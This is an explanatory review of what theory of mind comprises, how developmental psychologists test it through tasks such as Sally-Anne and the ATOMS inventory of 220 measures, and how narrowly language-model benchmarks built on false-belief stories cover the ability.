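# The components of theory of mind and how well AI benchmarks cover them

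## What theory of mind is and how it is tested

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and to use those states to explain or predict behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of watching a woman dig through her purse and supposing that she wants something, probably her phone, and thinks it is in there. People make such guesses all day, mostly without noticing. Since the early 1980s, developmental psychologists have studied how children acquire this ability. More recently, AI researchers have used the psychologists' tests to examine large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

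### Where the idea came from

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a paper about a chimpanzee. They applied it to any individual, ape or human, that attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because one cannot observe mental states directly and has to infer them, and because one can use the inferred states to predict what someone will do. A child or an ape can have a theory of mind without being able to put any of this into words.

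Their list of mental states began with purpose or intention, which they thought people attribute most widely, followed by knowledge, belief, thinking, doubt, guessing, pretending and liking. They added promise and trust and said the list was not complete. Later researchers have categorized mental states differently. *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020) gathered 220 tests and sorted what they assess into seven categories: emotions, desires, intentions, percepts (what a person sees, hears or otherwise senses), knowledge, beliefs, and the understanding of non-literal communication such as sarcasm. But the core definition has hardly changed. *Theory of Mind in Childhood* (Poulin-Dubois, 2025) still describes theory of mind as an ability to predict and explain what people do by attributing mental states to them.

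Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee named Sarah four short films of an actor in a cage trying to reach some bananas. The bananas were overhead, outside the bars, behind a box, or behind a box weighed down with cement blocks. The trainer paused each film near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, and left the room. One photograph showed the actor doing something that would solve the problem. Sarah chose that photograph on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks.

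Premack and Woodruff could rule out that Sarah was simply matching objects, because the same objects appeared in every scene. They could not yet rule out that she was completing a familiar sequence, or that she was using what they called empathy, in which she sees what the actor wants and picks what she would do in the actor's place. On the empathy reading, they wrote, she would still have a theory of mind, but one "restricted to purpose", which covers what the actor wants but not what the actor knows or believes. So Premack and Woodruff already allowed, in the founding paper, that an animal might have only part of a theory of mind.

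Several commentators on the paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw a more basic difficulty, which *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains with an example. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket, and an observer predicts that a hungry person will look there. The observer may be thinking about the person's beliefs, or may just know where the chocolate is. Either would lead to the same prediction unless the person falsely believes the chocolate is somewhere else.

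Dennett's own example was a puppet show in which Punch throws a box around to punish Judy, thinking she is inside, while the children watching know she has slipped out. According to Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016), Dennett took the children's squeals of anticipation as the sign that they understood Punch's mistake, and he hoped for a test that was natural and ideally wordless. Psychologists instead developed tests in which an adult tells a child a story and then asks questions about it.

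### The Sally-Anne story, step by step

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first of these false-belief tasks in 1983, with a boy called Maxi whose chocolate moves from one place to another while he is out of the room. Two years later Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted the design for children with autism. Theirs is the version that most people now know. An experimenter acts it out with two dolls:

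1. Sally puts her marble in a basket.
2. Sally leaves.
3. While she is away, Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in a box.
4. Sally comes back and wants her marble.

The experimenter then asks the belief question and, in most versions, two control questions, which check that the child followed and remembers the story. The child can answer the control questions without thinking about Sally's mind.

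| Question | Type | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where will Sally look for her marble? | Belief | Basket |
| Where is the marble really? | Reality control | Box |
| Where did Sally put the marble at the start? | Memory control | Basket |

To get the first answer right, the child has to notice that Sally was away during step 3, work out that she still believes what she believed at step 1, and predict her action from that belief while knowing that the marble is somewhere else. A child who tracks only the marble will say "box", and one who guesses between the two places will be right half the time.

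Each belief question is scored right or wrong. Researchers often drop children who miss the control questions, since a wrong answer from a child who didn't follow the story reveals nothing about their understanding of beliefs. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 false-belief studies. In its main analysis, which excluded conditions where many children missed the control questions, children answered 98% of those questions correctly. The typical three-year-old who fails the belief question therefore knows where the marble is and where it used to be, but still says Sally will look in the box.

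As the table shows, "basket" is the right answer to both the belief question and the memory question, so a child who always names the first hiding place would answer both correctly without considering Sally at all. Researchers can catch this with a true-belief version, in which Sally stays and watches the move, so the right answer to the belief question is "box".

The belief question here is first-order: it concerns what one person believes about the world. A second-order question concerns what one person believes about another person's belief. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" In the plain story the answer to both questions is the basket, so a useful second-order test needs a twist that makes the answers differ. Suppose Sally peeks through the window and sees the marble being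 moved, and Anne does not notice her. Sally now believes, correctly, that the marble is in the box, while Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. Further layers are possible in principle, but Premack and Woodruff left such embedded states out of their study, remarking that about four steps are enough to make humans uncomfortable.

The everyday word "test" blurs together several different things. Theory of mind is a construct, an ability that researchers infer from performance because nobody can observe it directly. A paradigm is a reusable design for a family of tests. For example, the stories about Maxi's chocolate and Sally's marble both use the change-of-location paradigm. A measure is a particular named test or questionnaire with its own materials and scoring, and it may exist in many versions. An item is one scored question. AI researchers mostly work with benchmarks, which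 are fixed collections of items with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

### How one test came to stand for the whole ability

Wimmer and Perner tested children on two stories. According to their abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page reproduces, none of the children between three and four pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of those between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine. Forgetting explained little of this, because when the four-to-six group answered wrongly, they had lost track of the object's first location only about a fifth of the time.

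Baron-Cohen and colleagues then used the task to test their prediction that children with autism would have a specific difficulty in attributing beliefs. They compared these children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome. Summarizing this and later work, Wellman and colleagues say that children with autism who reason competently about physical things often fail the task, while children with Down's syndrome and other delays, at an equivalent mental age, often pass. The short puppet story therefore appeared to separate a social difficulty from general ability.

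The age trend also appeared in pooled data from different versions of the task. Children answered incorrectly more than 80% of the time at two and a half, were right about half the time at three years eight months, and did reliably better than chance from four. Each additional year of age nearly tripled the odds of a correct answer. Using a puppet instead of a real person as the main character made no detectable difference, nor did asking what Maxi would think instead of where he would look. Children were no better at reporting their own earlier false beliefs than at reporting someone else's.

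The false-belief task became the standard test because its logic was sound and its result dependable. Researchers used false-belief scores to study whether family conversation, pretend play or family structure affected children's understanding of minds. Wellman and colleagues state that false-belief performance had come to serve as a marker for the understanding of people's minds in general.

### Why the shortcut became hard to defend

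The first of Bloom and German's two objections, made in 2000, was that passing the false-belief task takes more than theory of mind. A child has to follow two characters, remember two locations, understand that "will look" does not mean "should look", and resist answering with the object's actual location. In the false-photograph task, someone takes a picture of a scene, the scene then changes, and the child has to say what the picture shows. Three-year-olds fail this task too, although it involves no false beliefs, which suggests that at least part of their trouble with the Sally task has nothing to do with beliefs.

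Wellman and colleagues disagree with part of this. They found that several simplifications, such as presenting the move as a deliberate trick, roughly doubled the odds of a right answer at every age, but children still went from mostly wrong to mostly right as they got older. They conclude that children's concept of belief really does change in the preschool years. This is a fair reply to the first objection, but it doesn't address the second, because even a perfect false-belief test would measure only whether a child understands false belief.

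The second objection is that children understand a good deal about minds before they pass the Sally-Anne task. Bloom and German cite an experiment in which two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, sometimes with a parent present and sometimes not. When the children later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been absent. They were allowing for what the parent knew, though they would fail the task at that age. A comparison with autism supports the same objection. Typical three-year-olds and older children with autism can get the same failing score, yet the three-year-olds are far better at conversation, pretending and handling other people. If the score measured the whole ability, the two groups ought to resemble each other.

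Children understand other people's desires even earlier. In *Early Reasoning About Desires* (Repacholi and Gopnik, 1997), an experimenter tasted two foods in front of infants, showing disgust at one and pleasure at the other, and the infants were then tested on which food they expected her to want. Beaudoin and colleagues reviewed this and related work and concluded that children begin to appreciate other people's desires at around 18 months. Some researchers have also reported signs of false-belief understanding at 15 months, using measures such as where infants look, but other laboratories have failed to replicate several of those findings, and the dispute continues.

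Other parts of theory of mind develop later. According to Beaudoin and colleagues, children come to pass standard false-belief tasks between the ages of three and five, and improve on second-order ones between five and six. Sarcasm takes longer to master. The Harvard Laboratory for Developmental Studies (2003) found that six-year-olds could tell what a speaker meant by praising someone who had plainly done badly, though less consistently than adults, and noted earlier research in which younger children very rarely could. Children's understanding of sarcasm, white lies and faux pas (saying something hurtful or awkward without realising it) keeps maturing through adolescence, so a four-year-old who passes the Sally-Anne task is partway through a long development.

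Thirty years after the experiments with the chimpanzee Sarah, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the research and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand others' goals, intentions, perceptions and knowledge, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs. A yes or no answer to whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind would leave out most of these findings.

### The same story, given to a language model

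The Sally-Anne task is easy to convert to text. The story is a few sentences long, the answer is one word, and a program can generate any number of variants by filling templates with new names, objects and containers. ToMi, a benchmark from 2019, is built this way. Chen and colleagues explain that each ToMi story comes with reality, memory, first-order and second-order questions, and that under the proposed scoring a story counts as solved only if the model answers all of them correctly. This scoring keeps some of the rigor that control questions give the original task. Most of the more than ten recent benchmarks in their survey are based on established psychological tests such as Sally-Anne, and belief is the mental state that researchers have studied most.

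A benchmark of this kind produces a percentage score labelled "theory of mind". Psychologists had for decades treated false-belief performance as a marker for the whole ability, so people can easily take a high score to mean that a model "has" theory of mind and a low score to mean that it lacks it. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting debate. Some researchers report promising signs of the ability in language models, including a much-disputed claim that it had emerged in them, while others call the apparent ability superficial and unstable.

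Passing a false-belief task does not prove that a child has the other parts of theory of mind, but it is some evidence, because children tend to acquire them in a fairly regular order. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a set of five tasks that preschoolers in North America and Europe usually master in sequence. They first understand that people can want different things, then that people can believe different things, then that someone can be ignorant of something, then that someone can hold a false belief, and last that someone can hide what they feel. A child who passes the false-belief task has therefore probably mastered the three before it. A language model did not grow up among people, so its abilities may not follow the same order. It might solve the false-belief task about Sally's marble but misjudge what a disappointed friend wants, or the reverse. A benchmark made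 up only of false-belief tasks would not test whether the model understands what people want.

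## The review of 220 measures and its taxonomy

A benchmark of false-belief tasks leaves out desires, but finding everything it leaves out requires a list of the parts of theory of mind. Beaudoin and colleagues produced a detailed one in 2020, more or less as a by-product of a review meant to help researchers and clinicians find tests for children under six. Ziatabar Ahmadi, Jalaie and Ashayeri (2015), in *Validity and Reliability of Published Comprehensive Theory of Mind Tests*, had already reviewed tests for preschoolers, but they kept only 11 tests from 1,237 articles because they required each test to cover several abilities and come with information about how it was developed. That rule excluded every stand-alone task, including the Sally-Anne story, though psychologists mostly use stand-alone tasks.

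### From 3,207 records to 220 measures

Beaudoin and colleagues searched psychological and medical databases for papers published between 1983, the year of the Maxi study, and October 2019. They also searched the catalogues of nine test publishers by hand. Papers in the database search had to contain a word for children, a word for some kind of test, and one of six phrases: "theory of mind", "false belief", "perspective taking", "social attribution", "belief attribution" or "desires reasoning". Together, the searches produced 3,207 records.

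Two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts, and three screened the remaining full texts. They kept a study if it reported original data in English or French, included at least some children under six, and used a measure that gave each child a score or classification. This left 830 studies. To check their consistency, all the screeners independently judged the first 15% of the records at each stage. Agreement was high, at 89.9% of decisions in the first stage and 93.9% in the second, but these figures cover only the decisions about which studies to keep. Beaudoin and colleagues give no comparable figure for how consistently they sorted the tests into categories.

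Two of the review's six search phrases mention beliefs and one mentions desires, but none mentions emotions, intentions or sarcasm. The search could therefore miss a study of how toddlers understand intentions that never used the words "theory of mind". It did miss the paper in which Meltzoff introduced a well-known test of intention, where a toddler watches someone try and fail to do something and then completes the action. Beaudoin and colleagues blame the lack of a common vocabulary, since some researchers write "mentalizing" or "mind-reading" instead of "theory of mind". The search phrases probably inflated the share of belief studies a little, but not by enough to explain the size of the gap the team found.

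Getting from 830 studies to 220 measures took more judgement. Researchers adapt each other's tests freely, so Beaudoin and colleagues had to decide when a variation was different enough to count as a new measure. For example, they treated the Ernie and Linda tests as versions of Sally-Anne because both rely on an object moving while someone isn't looking. A stricter or looser rule would have changed the total, so 220 is best read as a rough indication of how many tests there are.

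Beaudoin and colleagues then grouped the tests by what each required a child to understand. The seven categories are therefore based on what psychologists have chosen to test rather than on a theory of how the mind works. They say their main purpose was to organize a large amount of data, and that existing theories provide little detail about what theory of mind is made of. They named the result Abilities in Theory of Mind Space, or ATOMS.

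An ability could therefore enter ATOMS only if someone had built a scored test of it for young children. Premack and Woodruff listed doubt and guessing as mental states, but neither has an entry in ATOMS.

### What the seven categories contain

A study can use several tests, so the shares in this table add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Measures | Studies using them | Share of the 830 studies |
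|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 49 | 627 | 75.5% |
| Emotions | 37 | 198 | 23.9% |
| Desires | 26 | 178 | 21.4% |
| Knowledge | 25 | 163 | 19.6% |
| Percepts | 26 | 97 | 11.7% |
| Intentions | 16 | 36 | 4.3% |
| Non-literal communication | 16 | 30 | 3.6% |
| Comprehensive measures, which span several categories | 25 | 194 | 23.4% |

Beliefs account for less than a quarter of the measures but three quarters of the studies. Psychologists have developed many tests for the other categories but still mostly use the belief tests. The average belief measure appears in about 13 studies, and the average intention measure in about two. Someone who wants to test a neglected part of theory of mind can usually find an existing test, but often one that few researchers have used.

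Researchers have continued to focus on false belief. *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (2025), a systematic review of research on one population, also found that false belief was the most studied component, and that intention and irony needed more research.

Beaudoin and colleagues divided the seven categories into 39 sub-abilities. Three of these, in the emotion, belief and non-literal categories, are composite entries for tests that combine several abilities from the same category. The other 36 are single sub-abilities. In the next table, the number after each one is the number of studies that tested it.

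| Category | Single sub-abilities |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | A familiar container with unexpected contents (414); an object that moves unseen (396); linking beliefs to actions or emotions (154); something that looks, sounds or smells like something else (143); second-order beliefs (94); a predictable sequence that breaks off (1) |
| Emotions | Hidden emotions (107); typical reactions to a situation (66); atypical reactions (44); mixed emotions (16); bad feelings after doing wrong (8); ways of regulating emotions (8); different people's feelings about the same event (4) |
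| Desires | Different people wanting different things (130); the effect of desires on emotions and actions (49); several desires in one person (5); explaining an action that contradicts a desire (1) |
| Knowledge | Seeing or hearing as a source of knowledge (149); being told or being familiar with something (10); the need to know of a thing in order to pretend it (3); the greater interest of new things (3) |
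| Percepts | What another person can see (80); harder cases that require mental rotation (14); the link between seeing and acting (6); what another person can hear (1) |
| Intentions | Predicting actions from intentions (13); completing a failed action (12); the same action or result with different intentions (12); explaining events by intentions (2); seeing intentions in ambiguous figures (1) |
| Non-literal communication | Irony and sarcasm (19); white lies (14); self-serving lies (13); jokes (11); saying something false without knowing it (11); faux pas (6) |

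Thirteen of the 36 entries rest on a single measure, and four of those rest on a single study, including understanding what another person can hear. Every entry has an existing test, but many have very little research behind them.

The entries also differ in kind. Most of those under emotions cover different things a child has to understand. A child might know, for example, that people hide their feelings without knowing that someone can feel two things at once. But four of the six entries under beliefs are different ways of giving a character a false belief. The character hasn't looked inside the container, didn't see the object move, was fooled by an appearance, or expected a pattern to continue. The child has to understand much the same thing each time. A simple count of sub-abilities is therefore misleading, because a test could cover four of the 36 while measuring only first-order false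 beliefs.

Some of the research outside the belief category probably comes from a single instrument, the Theory of Mind Scale that Wellman and Liu published in 2004. Beaudoin and colleagues counted each study that used the scale under comprehensive measures and, where they had enough information, again under each of the scale's tasks. Three of those tasks concern different desires, access to knowledge, and the difference between real and apparent emotion. The matching sub-abilities are the most studied in their categories, with 130 of the 178 desire studies, 149 of the 163 knowledge studies and 107 of the 198 emotion studies. Ziatabar Ahmadi and colleagues describe each task as having one question about the character's mental state or behaviour and one control or contrast question. A study that uses the scale therefore counts as a study of desires because of one question about them.

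### Where Beaudoin and colleagues drew the line

Beaudoin and colleagues took their definition of theory of mind from Bird and Viding's 2014 model of empathy. The model separates theory of mind, the representation of mental states, from empathy, catching someone else's emotion while knowing that the emotion is the other person's. It also has separate systems for classifying emotional signals, such as facial expressions and tones of voice, and for working out what people are likely to feel in a given situation. For example, someone who sees people dressed in black at a cemetery can tell that they are probably sad without considering what any one of them is thinking.

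This definition excluded one of the best-known tests in the field, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's state of mind. Beaudoin and colleagues judged that it mainly tests how well people classify emotional signals. They left out imitation and joint attention, where a child and an adult attend to the same thing together, because they regard these as precursors of theory of mind. They left out moral reasoning, cooperation and competition because these draw on much else besides theory of mind. They also excluded tests of whether children use or understand words such as "know" and "believe".

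Not all the included measures clearly fit the definition. "Typical emotional reactions" has 19 measures, more than any other sub-ability, and involves inferring how someone feels from a situation that usually produces that feeling, or inferring the situation from the feeling. This is very similar to the cemetery example, which the definition places outside theory of mind. A gaze-following task appears under percepts, although Beaudoin and colleagues call gaze following a precursor in their introduction. Neither case is a serious error, but another team using the same definition could have produced a different list.

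Stricter criteria would have made the list of measures much shorter. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) examined the classic tests and concluded that people can pass most of them without representing another person's mental state, and some without representing any mental state. Beaudoin and colleagues mostly sorted tests by subject, which doesn't show what a person needs to do to pass them. For example, someone who knows only that funerals are sad could pass a test about sadness.

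Beaudoin and colleagues also put each measure in only one category, even if it involved several. In one task, an elephant called Ella sees a can of her favourite drink, not knowing that somebody has replaced the contents with a drink she dislikes, and the child has to say how she feels. The child needs to understand what Ella wants, what she believes and how the two combine to make her happy. The researchers put the task under beliefs but acknowledged that it also involves emotions and desires. Their counts therefore understate how often tests involve more than one mental state, and anyone who labels benchmark questions with these categories will face the same problem.

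The review does not cover control tasks, which make demands on memory and attention similar to those of theory-of-mind tests but require no reasoning about minds. One example is the false-photograph task that Bloom and German used in their argument. Beaudoin and colleagues mention a version in which a sign, rather than a person, is wrong about an object's location, and they note that other researchers increasingly recommend such tasks. ATOMS is a list of abilities, so it has no category for them.

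The age limit affects the numbers more than anything else. Children master sarcasm and faux pas late, so a review of children under six is likely to include few studies of these, and the 3.6% for non-literal communication is weak evidence that psychologists have neglected it. Age can't explain the 4.3% for intentions, because researchers have tested the understanding of intentions in babies as young as six months. The review's method is a likelier cause. Its search had no phrase for intentions, and Beaudoin and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly captured the indirect methods, such as tracking where infants look, that researchers often use with children under two.

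### What is known about the quality of the tests

Beaudoin and colleagues also recorded whether anyone had checked that the tests measure consistently. There are three common measures of consistency. Internal consistency is how strongly children who do well on some items in a test tend to do well on the rest. Inter-rater reliability is how closely two people agree when scoring the same answers. Test-retest reliability is how similar children's results are to their earlier ones when they retake the test.

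Of the 220 measures, only 37 had any information on internal consistency, 62 on inter-rater reliability and 18 on test-retest reliability. Whenever researchers reported the recommended statistic for inter-rater reliability, it reached the usual minimum of 0.70. Scoring is therefore not the main problem, as expected when most answers are simply right or wrong.

The results for test-retest reliability are less reassuring. Only three measures reached 0.70 in every study that reported the recommended statistics. Change-of-location tasks, which include Sally-Anne, were not among them. One study supported their reliability and two were less favourable, which is very little evidence either way for a paradigm that appears in nearly half of all the studies.

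Part of the reason is that many of the measures have only one or two items for a given ability. A child who guesses between two answers will pass a two-item test a quarter of the time, and a one-item test can't have internal consistency because there are no other items to compare it with. Beaudoin and colleagues add that such short tests treat the ability as something a child either has or lacks, when it is more likely a matter of degree.

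Few researchers had checked whether scores are related to anything outside the test. Only ten measures had evidence of a link with some measure of social ability, and seven of these were comprehensive.

These figures show how much information exists, and a measure with none reported may still be a good one. For instance, Beaudoin and colleagues left out reliability results that researchers had calculated for several tests combined, because those results do not apply to any one test. They also warn that a result for one version of a test may not hold for another, which is a concern for the Theory of Mind Scale because researchers have used versions with three to seven items.

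Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions. *Measuring Theory of Mind* (Baumeister, Wolfer and colleagues, 2024) compared five reviews of the field, including a 2023 review by Fu and colleagues that covered 127 measures. The complaints in these reviews included a mismatch between how researchers define theory of mind and what their tests measure, heavy demands on language, and a lack of evidence about the tests' quality. The 2024 paper singled out the Theory of Mind Task Battery, developed by Hutchins and colleagues, as a promising test that covers a range of abilities and has known psychometric properties. However, the battery has only one item for each ability. Testing time with young children is limited, so covering more abilities usually means asking fewer questions about each.

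### Tests for older children and adults

After preschool, both the abilities and the tests for them change. In 2022, Osterhaus and Bosacki reviewed what psychologists call advanced theory of mind. According to Baumeister and colleagues, the review focused on how researchers define it and how they classify the tasks. A separate paper by Osterhaus and colleagues (2022) names the eyes test and the faux pas test as prominent measures of it. Beaudoin and colleagues had excluded the eyes test and found the faux pas test in only six studies.

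Happé's Strange Stories, from 1994, illustrate what the older tests add. Each of the 24 short stories ends by asking whether what a character said was true and why they said it. ATOMS has entries for several of the story types, including white lies, jokes and sarcasm, but the set that Ziatabar Ahmadi and colleagues describe also covers four that have no separate entry there. These are persuasion, figures of speech, misunderstandings and double bluffs, where someone tells the truth expecting the listener to take it for a lie. The Theory of Mind Inventory, a questionnaire for parents, goes further and asks whether a child can tell knowing from guessing and understands that people actively interpret what they see and hear.

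In *Comprehensive Assessments of Theory of Mind Abilities for School-Age Children*, Poll, Drexler and colleagues (2023) reviewed assessments for ages 5 to 21. They included only those that cover both the cognitive side of theory of mind (thoughts) and the affective side (emotions), and that appeared in at least three of the 27 records they found. Nine assessments qualified. Using an international set of standards for health measurement, Poll and colleagues recommended four of the nine for clinical use, though this required only "at least low-quality evidence" for internal consistency. One of the four is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire in which people rate their own empathy. Beaudoin and colleagues would probably have left it out because they separate empathy from theory of mind.

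The largest inventory of measures for adults is *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind* (Yeung, Apperly and Devine, 2024). It covers papers from 1978 to January 2022 and lists 75 measures used in 273 studies of adults without a psychiatric or neurological condition. The belief tasks that dominate research on children are rare in these studies. Eight studies combined first-order and second-order false-belief tasks, and two used the first-order task alone. The eyes test appears in 149 studies, more than half of the total, followed by the Strange Stories in 33, the faux pas test in 28, and the Hinting Task, in which participants say what somebody really means by an indirect remark, in 25.

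The eyes test is the most popular test for adults, but Beaudoin and colleagues did not consider it a test of theory of mind. Yeung and colleagues included it because they included every test that its users presented as one. They share the doubt, though, and cite evidence that it measures the perception of emotions instead. If it does, the research on adults is about as lopsided as the research on children.

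The adult measures test some abilities that ATOMS lacks. In one, people listen to recorded speech and judge the speaker's state of mind from the voice. Others cover insinuations or managing another person's emotions. In the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition, viewers watch a dinner party and answer questions about what the guests are thinking and feeling. They have to use words, faces and context together, as they would in real life.

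A few measures assess whether people think about minds without being asked to. Yeung and colleagues call this the propensity to use theory of mind, as distinct from the ability. An adult might be able to work out what a colleague wants but seldom do so. In one measure of propensity, researchers show people a video, ask them to describe it and calculate the proportion of their statements that mention thoughts or feelings. There are no right or wrong answers.

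The evidence on quality is patchy here too. Yeung and colleagues found information on internal consistency for 34 of the 75 measures, a much higher share than for the children's tests, but information on test-retest reliability for only six (8%), the same share Beaudoin and colleagues found. Many of the tests are also too easy for adults. About half of the measures with usable data had at least one part on which the average participant scored above 85%, which leaves little room to tell people apart. Only 26 of the 75 were designed to measure differences between individual adults. Most of the others were designed to compare groups, such as people with and without a diagnosis. In *Reliability of theory of mind tasks in schizophrenia, ASD, and nonclinical populations*, Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2025) pooled the available reliability figures and found that only two tasks, the faux pas test and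 the dinner-party film, had satisfactory reliability across populations, and few studies supported even this finding.

Yeung and colleagues excluded studies that relied only on self-report, because people's ratings of their own ability hardly correlate with their performance. *Measurement of mentalizing* (2025), by contrast, covers 57 text-based measures for adults, 52 of which concern how people understand their own minds. Theory of mind includes this by definition, yet none of the 36 descriptions in ATOMS mentions it. The 2025 review has its own scheme of 18 components and also records whom each measure is about, such as oneself or an unspecified other person. No two measures matched completely on both components and person. Raters who used the scheme to classify the measures agreed 75% of the time, well below the agreement that Beaudoin and colleagues reached on which studies to include.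 It seems much easier to agree that a test measures theory of mind than to agree on which part of it the test measures.

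## Tests of what others see, know and believe

In the Sally-Anne story, Sally doesn't see the marble move, so she doesn't know where it is and still believes it is in the basket. Psychologists test each of these steps separately, with tasks that ATOMS lists under percepts, knowledge and beliefs. A child can manage one step and fail the next. Most of the tasks can also be passed with little or no thought about the other person, usually by following a simple rule that happens to give the right answer.

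### Seeing and hearing

The simplest kind of perspective-taking, which psychologists call level 1, is judging whether another person can see something. In the standard test, an experimenter sits opposite a child and holds up a card with a cat on one side and a dog on the other. The child sees the cat and has to say what the experimenter sees. Children as young as three correctly answer "the dog", according to *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking*.

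The card shows only two animals, so a child could be right every time by naming the one they can't see. Hiding games are harder to pass this way. Moll and Kadipasaoglu (2013), in *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking*, describe one in which three-year-olds hid a doll in a house so that none of several policemen could see her.

Two-year-olds' actions show some of the same understanding. When an adult is searching for something, 24-month-olds tend to hand over an object that the adult can't see rather than one in plain view. In a similar experiment with 31-month-olds, though, the adult looked at the visible object while asking where the other one was. Moll and Kadipasaoglu point out that the children could have used the simple rule that people don't search for what they are already looking at. Children under three also can't hide an object from an adult by putting a barrier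 in front of it, so their understanding of what others see is still incomplete.

Level 2 perspective-taking is the ability to work out how something looks from another position. In one test, a drawing of a turtle lies on a table between the child and the experimenter, with the turtle's feet towards the child. The child sees the turtle standing on its feet and has to say that the experimenter sees it lying on its back. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* reports that children usually succeed at about age four. Younger children can correctly describe the turtle from their own seat whichever way up it is, so they don't fail for lack of vocabulary.

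Here too a child could pass by always giving the opposite of what they see. Picture-taking tasks make this harder, because the child has to choose which of several photographs a photographer standing elsewhere would take. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?*, cite an earlier study in which four-year-olds chose correctly 35% of the time and eight-year-olds 76%. They then tested 163 four-year-olds with the photographer on the child's own side, a quarter turn away, or directly opposite. The children did best from their own side and worst at the quarter turn, even though the opposite side is further round. One possible reason is that reversing your own view helps only when the photographer is opposite. But when the objects were geometric solids, the children picked their own view most often when the photographer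 was opposite, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Ding and colleagues warn against inferring children's strategies from their scores.

The age at which children succeed also depends on what they are asked. In a task with coloured filters, three-year-olds were right on 71% of trials when they only had to act on how something looked to an adult. When they had to compare the adult's view with their own, they were right on 44%, no better than chance. Children of four and a half did about equally well on both. Children succeed much later on Jean Piaget's three mountains task, in which they look at a model landscape and indicate how an observer sees it from another position. They make many errors on it up to the age of nine or ten, according to *Picturing perspectives*. A report that a child "has level 2 perspective-taking" could therefore refer to an ability that develops at three or at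 ten.

There is far less research on understanding what others hear. In *The sound of social cognition*, Williamson, Brooks and Meltzoff gave two- and three-year-olds a loud object and a quiet one, and asked them either to wake a doll or to let her sleep. The children chose objects to suit the goal and adjusted how much noise they made with them. This suggests that they took the doll's hearing into account, although a child who had only learned that noise wakes people would do the same.

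### Knowing

The see-know task tests whether a child understands that seeing leads to knowing. In the version used in *Montessori Preschool Elevates and Equalizes Child Outcomes*, the experimenter shows a child what is in the drawer of a doll-sized bureau, then brings out a doll and explains that she has not seen inside. The experimenter asks whether the doll knows what is in the drawer and whether she has seen inside it. To pass, the child must answer both questions correctly, which children can usually do at three or four. Since both correct answers are "no", a child who says "no" to everything also passes. Adding a second doll who has looked in the drawer would reveal this, because the correct answers about her would be "yes".

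The experimenter tells the child that the doll hasn't looked, so the child doesn't have to work out what the doll can see. In everyday life people have to work out both what someone sees and what that person therefore knows or believes. They also have to set aside their own knowledge, which is difficult even for adults. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which adults and children aged four to seven judged whether a newcomer could identify a picture from a small visible part. Those who had already seen the whole picture overestimated the newcomer's chances. Psychologists call this bias the curse of knowledge.

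*Conceptual perspective taking* reports that children don't understand until after about age six that someone who sees the same part of an object as they do may be unable to identify it. A four-year-old who passes the see-know task may therefore be using the cruder rule that anyone who has looked knows.

People also learn things by being told. *Mental files theory of mind* describes an experiment with a puppet called Heinz and a die that is also an eraser. While Heinz is away, the experimenter shows the child the die's double use and asks whether Heinz knows about it. The right answer is "no". In some conditions Heinz then sees the die, and in others he sits behind a screen and can only hear about it. Versions like these show whether a child understands that knowledge can come from different sources or only checks whether somebody looked.

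Another kind of knowledge test, which babies can take, depends on what is new to someone. A child and an adult play with some toys, and the child plays with one more while the adult is away. The adult then looks at all the toys and excitedly asks for one without saying which. Moll and Kadipasaoglu report that 12-month-olds gave the adult the toy that was new to her, although all the toys were equally familiar to the infants. In a stricter version, one toy was new to the child and another was new to the adult. Infants of 13 months chose the toy that was new to themselves, while 19-month-olds chose the one that was new to the adult. The younger infants may have learned only that people get excited about new things, without considering who the things are new to.

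Children may not come to understand seeing, knowing and believing in that order. In one experiment, two-year-olds understood that an adult didn't know a toy if she had left while they played with it, but they behaved as if she did know it if she had stayed with a barrier blocking her view. Moll and Kadipasaoglu conclude that children keep track of what others have experienced before they can work out what others see at a given moment. Most AI benchmarks use stories in which a character leaves, so they test the kind of ignorance that toddlers recognize more easily.

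### Believing

In the Sally-Anne story, a character has a false belief because someone moves an object. The tasks in the next table test beliefs in other ways, and each has its own weakness.

| Task | What happens | Question | Right answer | How to be right without considering the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected contents | A sweet box turns out to hold a key | What will someone who has never looked inside think is in it? | Sweets | Name what the box shows |
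| Appearance and identity | A sponge looks like a rock | What will someone who has only seen it think it is? | A rock | Say what it looks like |
| Action from a stated belief | A girl thinks her cat is in the garage, and the child thinks it is in the bushes | Where will she look? | The garage | Repeat the place linked with the girl |
| Emotion from a belief | Ella the elephant sees a can of her favourite drink with the wrong contents | How does she feel before she drinks? | Happy | Assume that favourite drinks make people happy |

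Children usually pass the contents task at four to four and a half, the same age at which they pass the Sally-Anne task, according to *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*. Researchers can also ask what the child thought was in the box before the experimenter opened it, and Bloom and German note that younger children typically get this wrong too.

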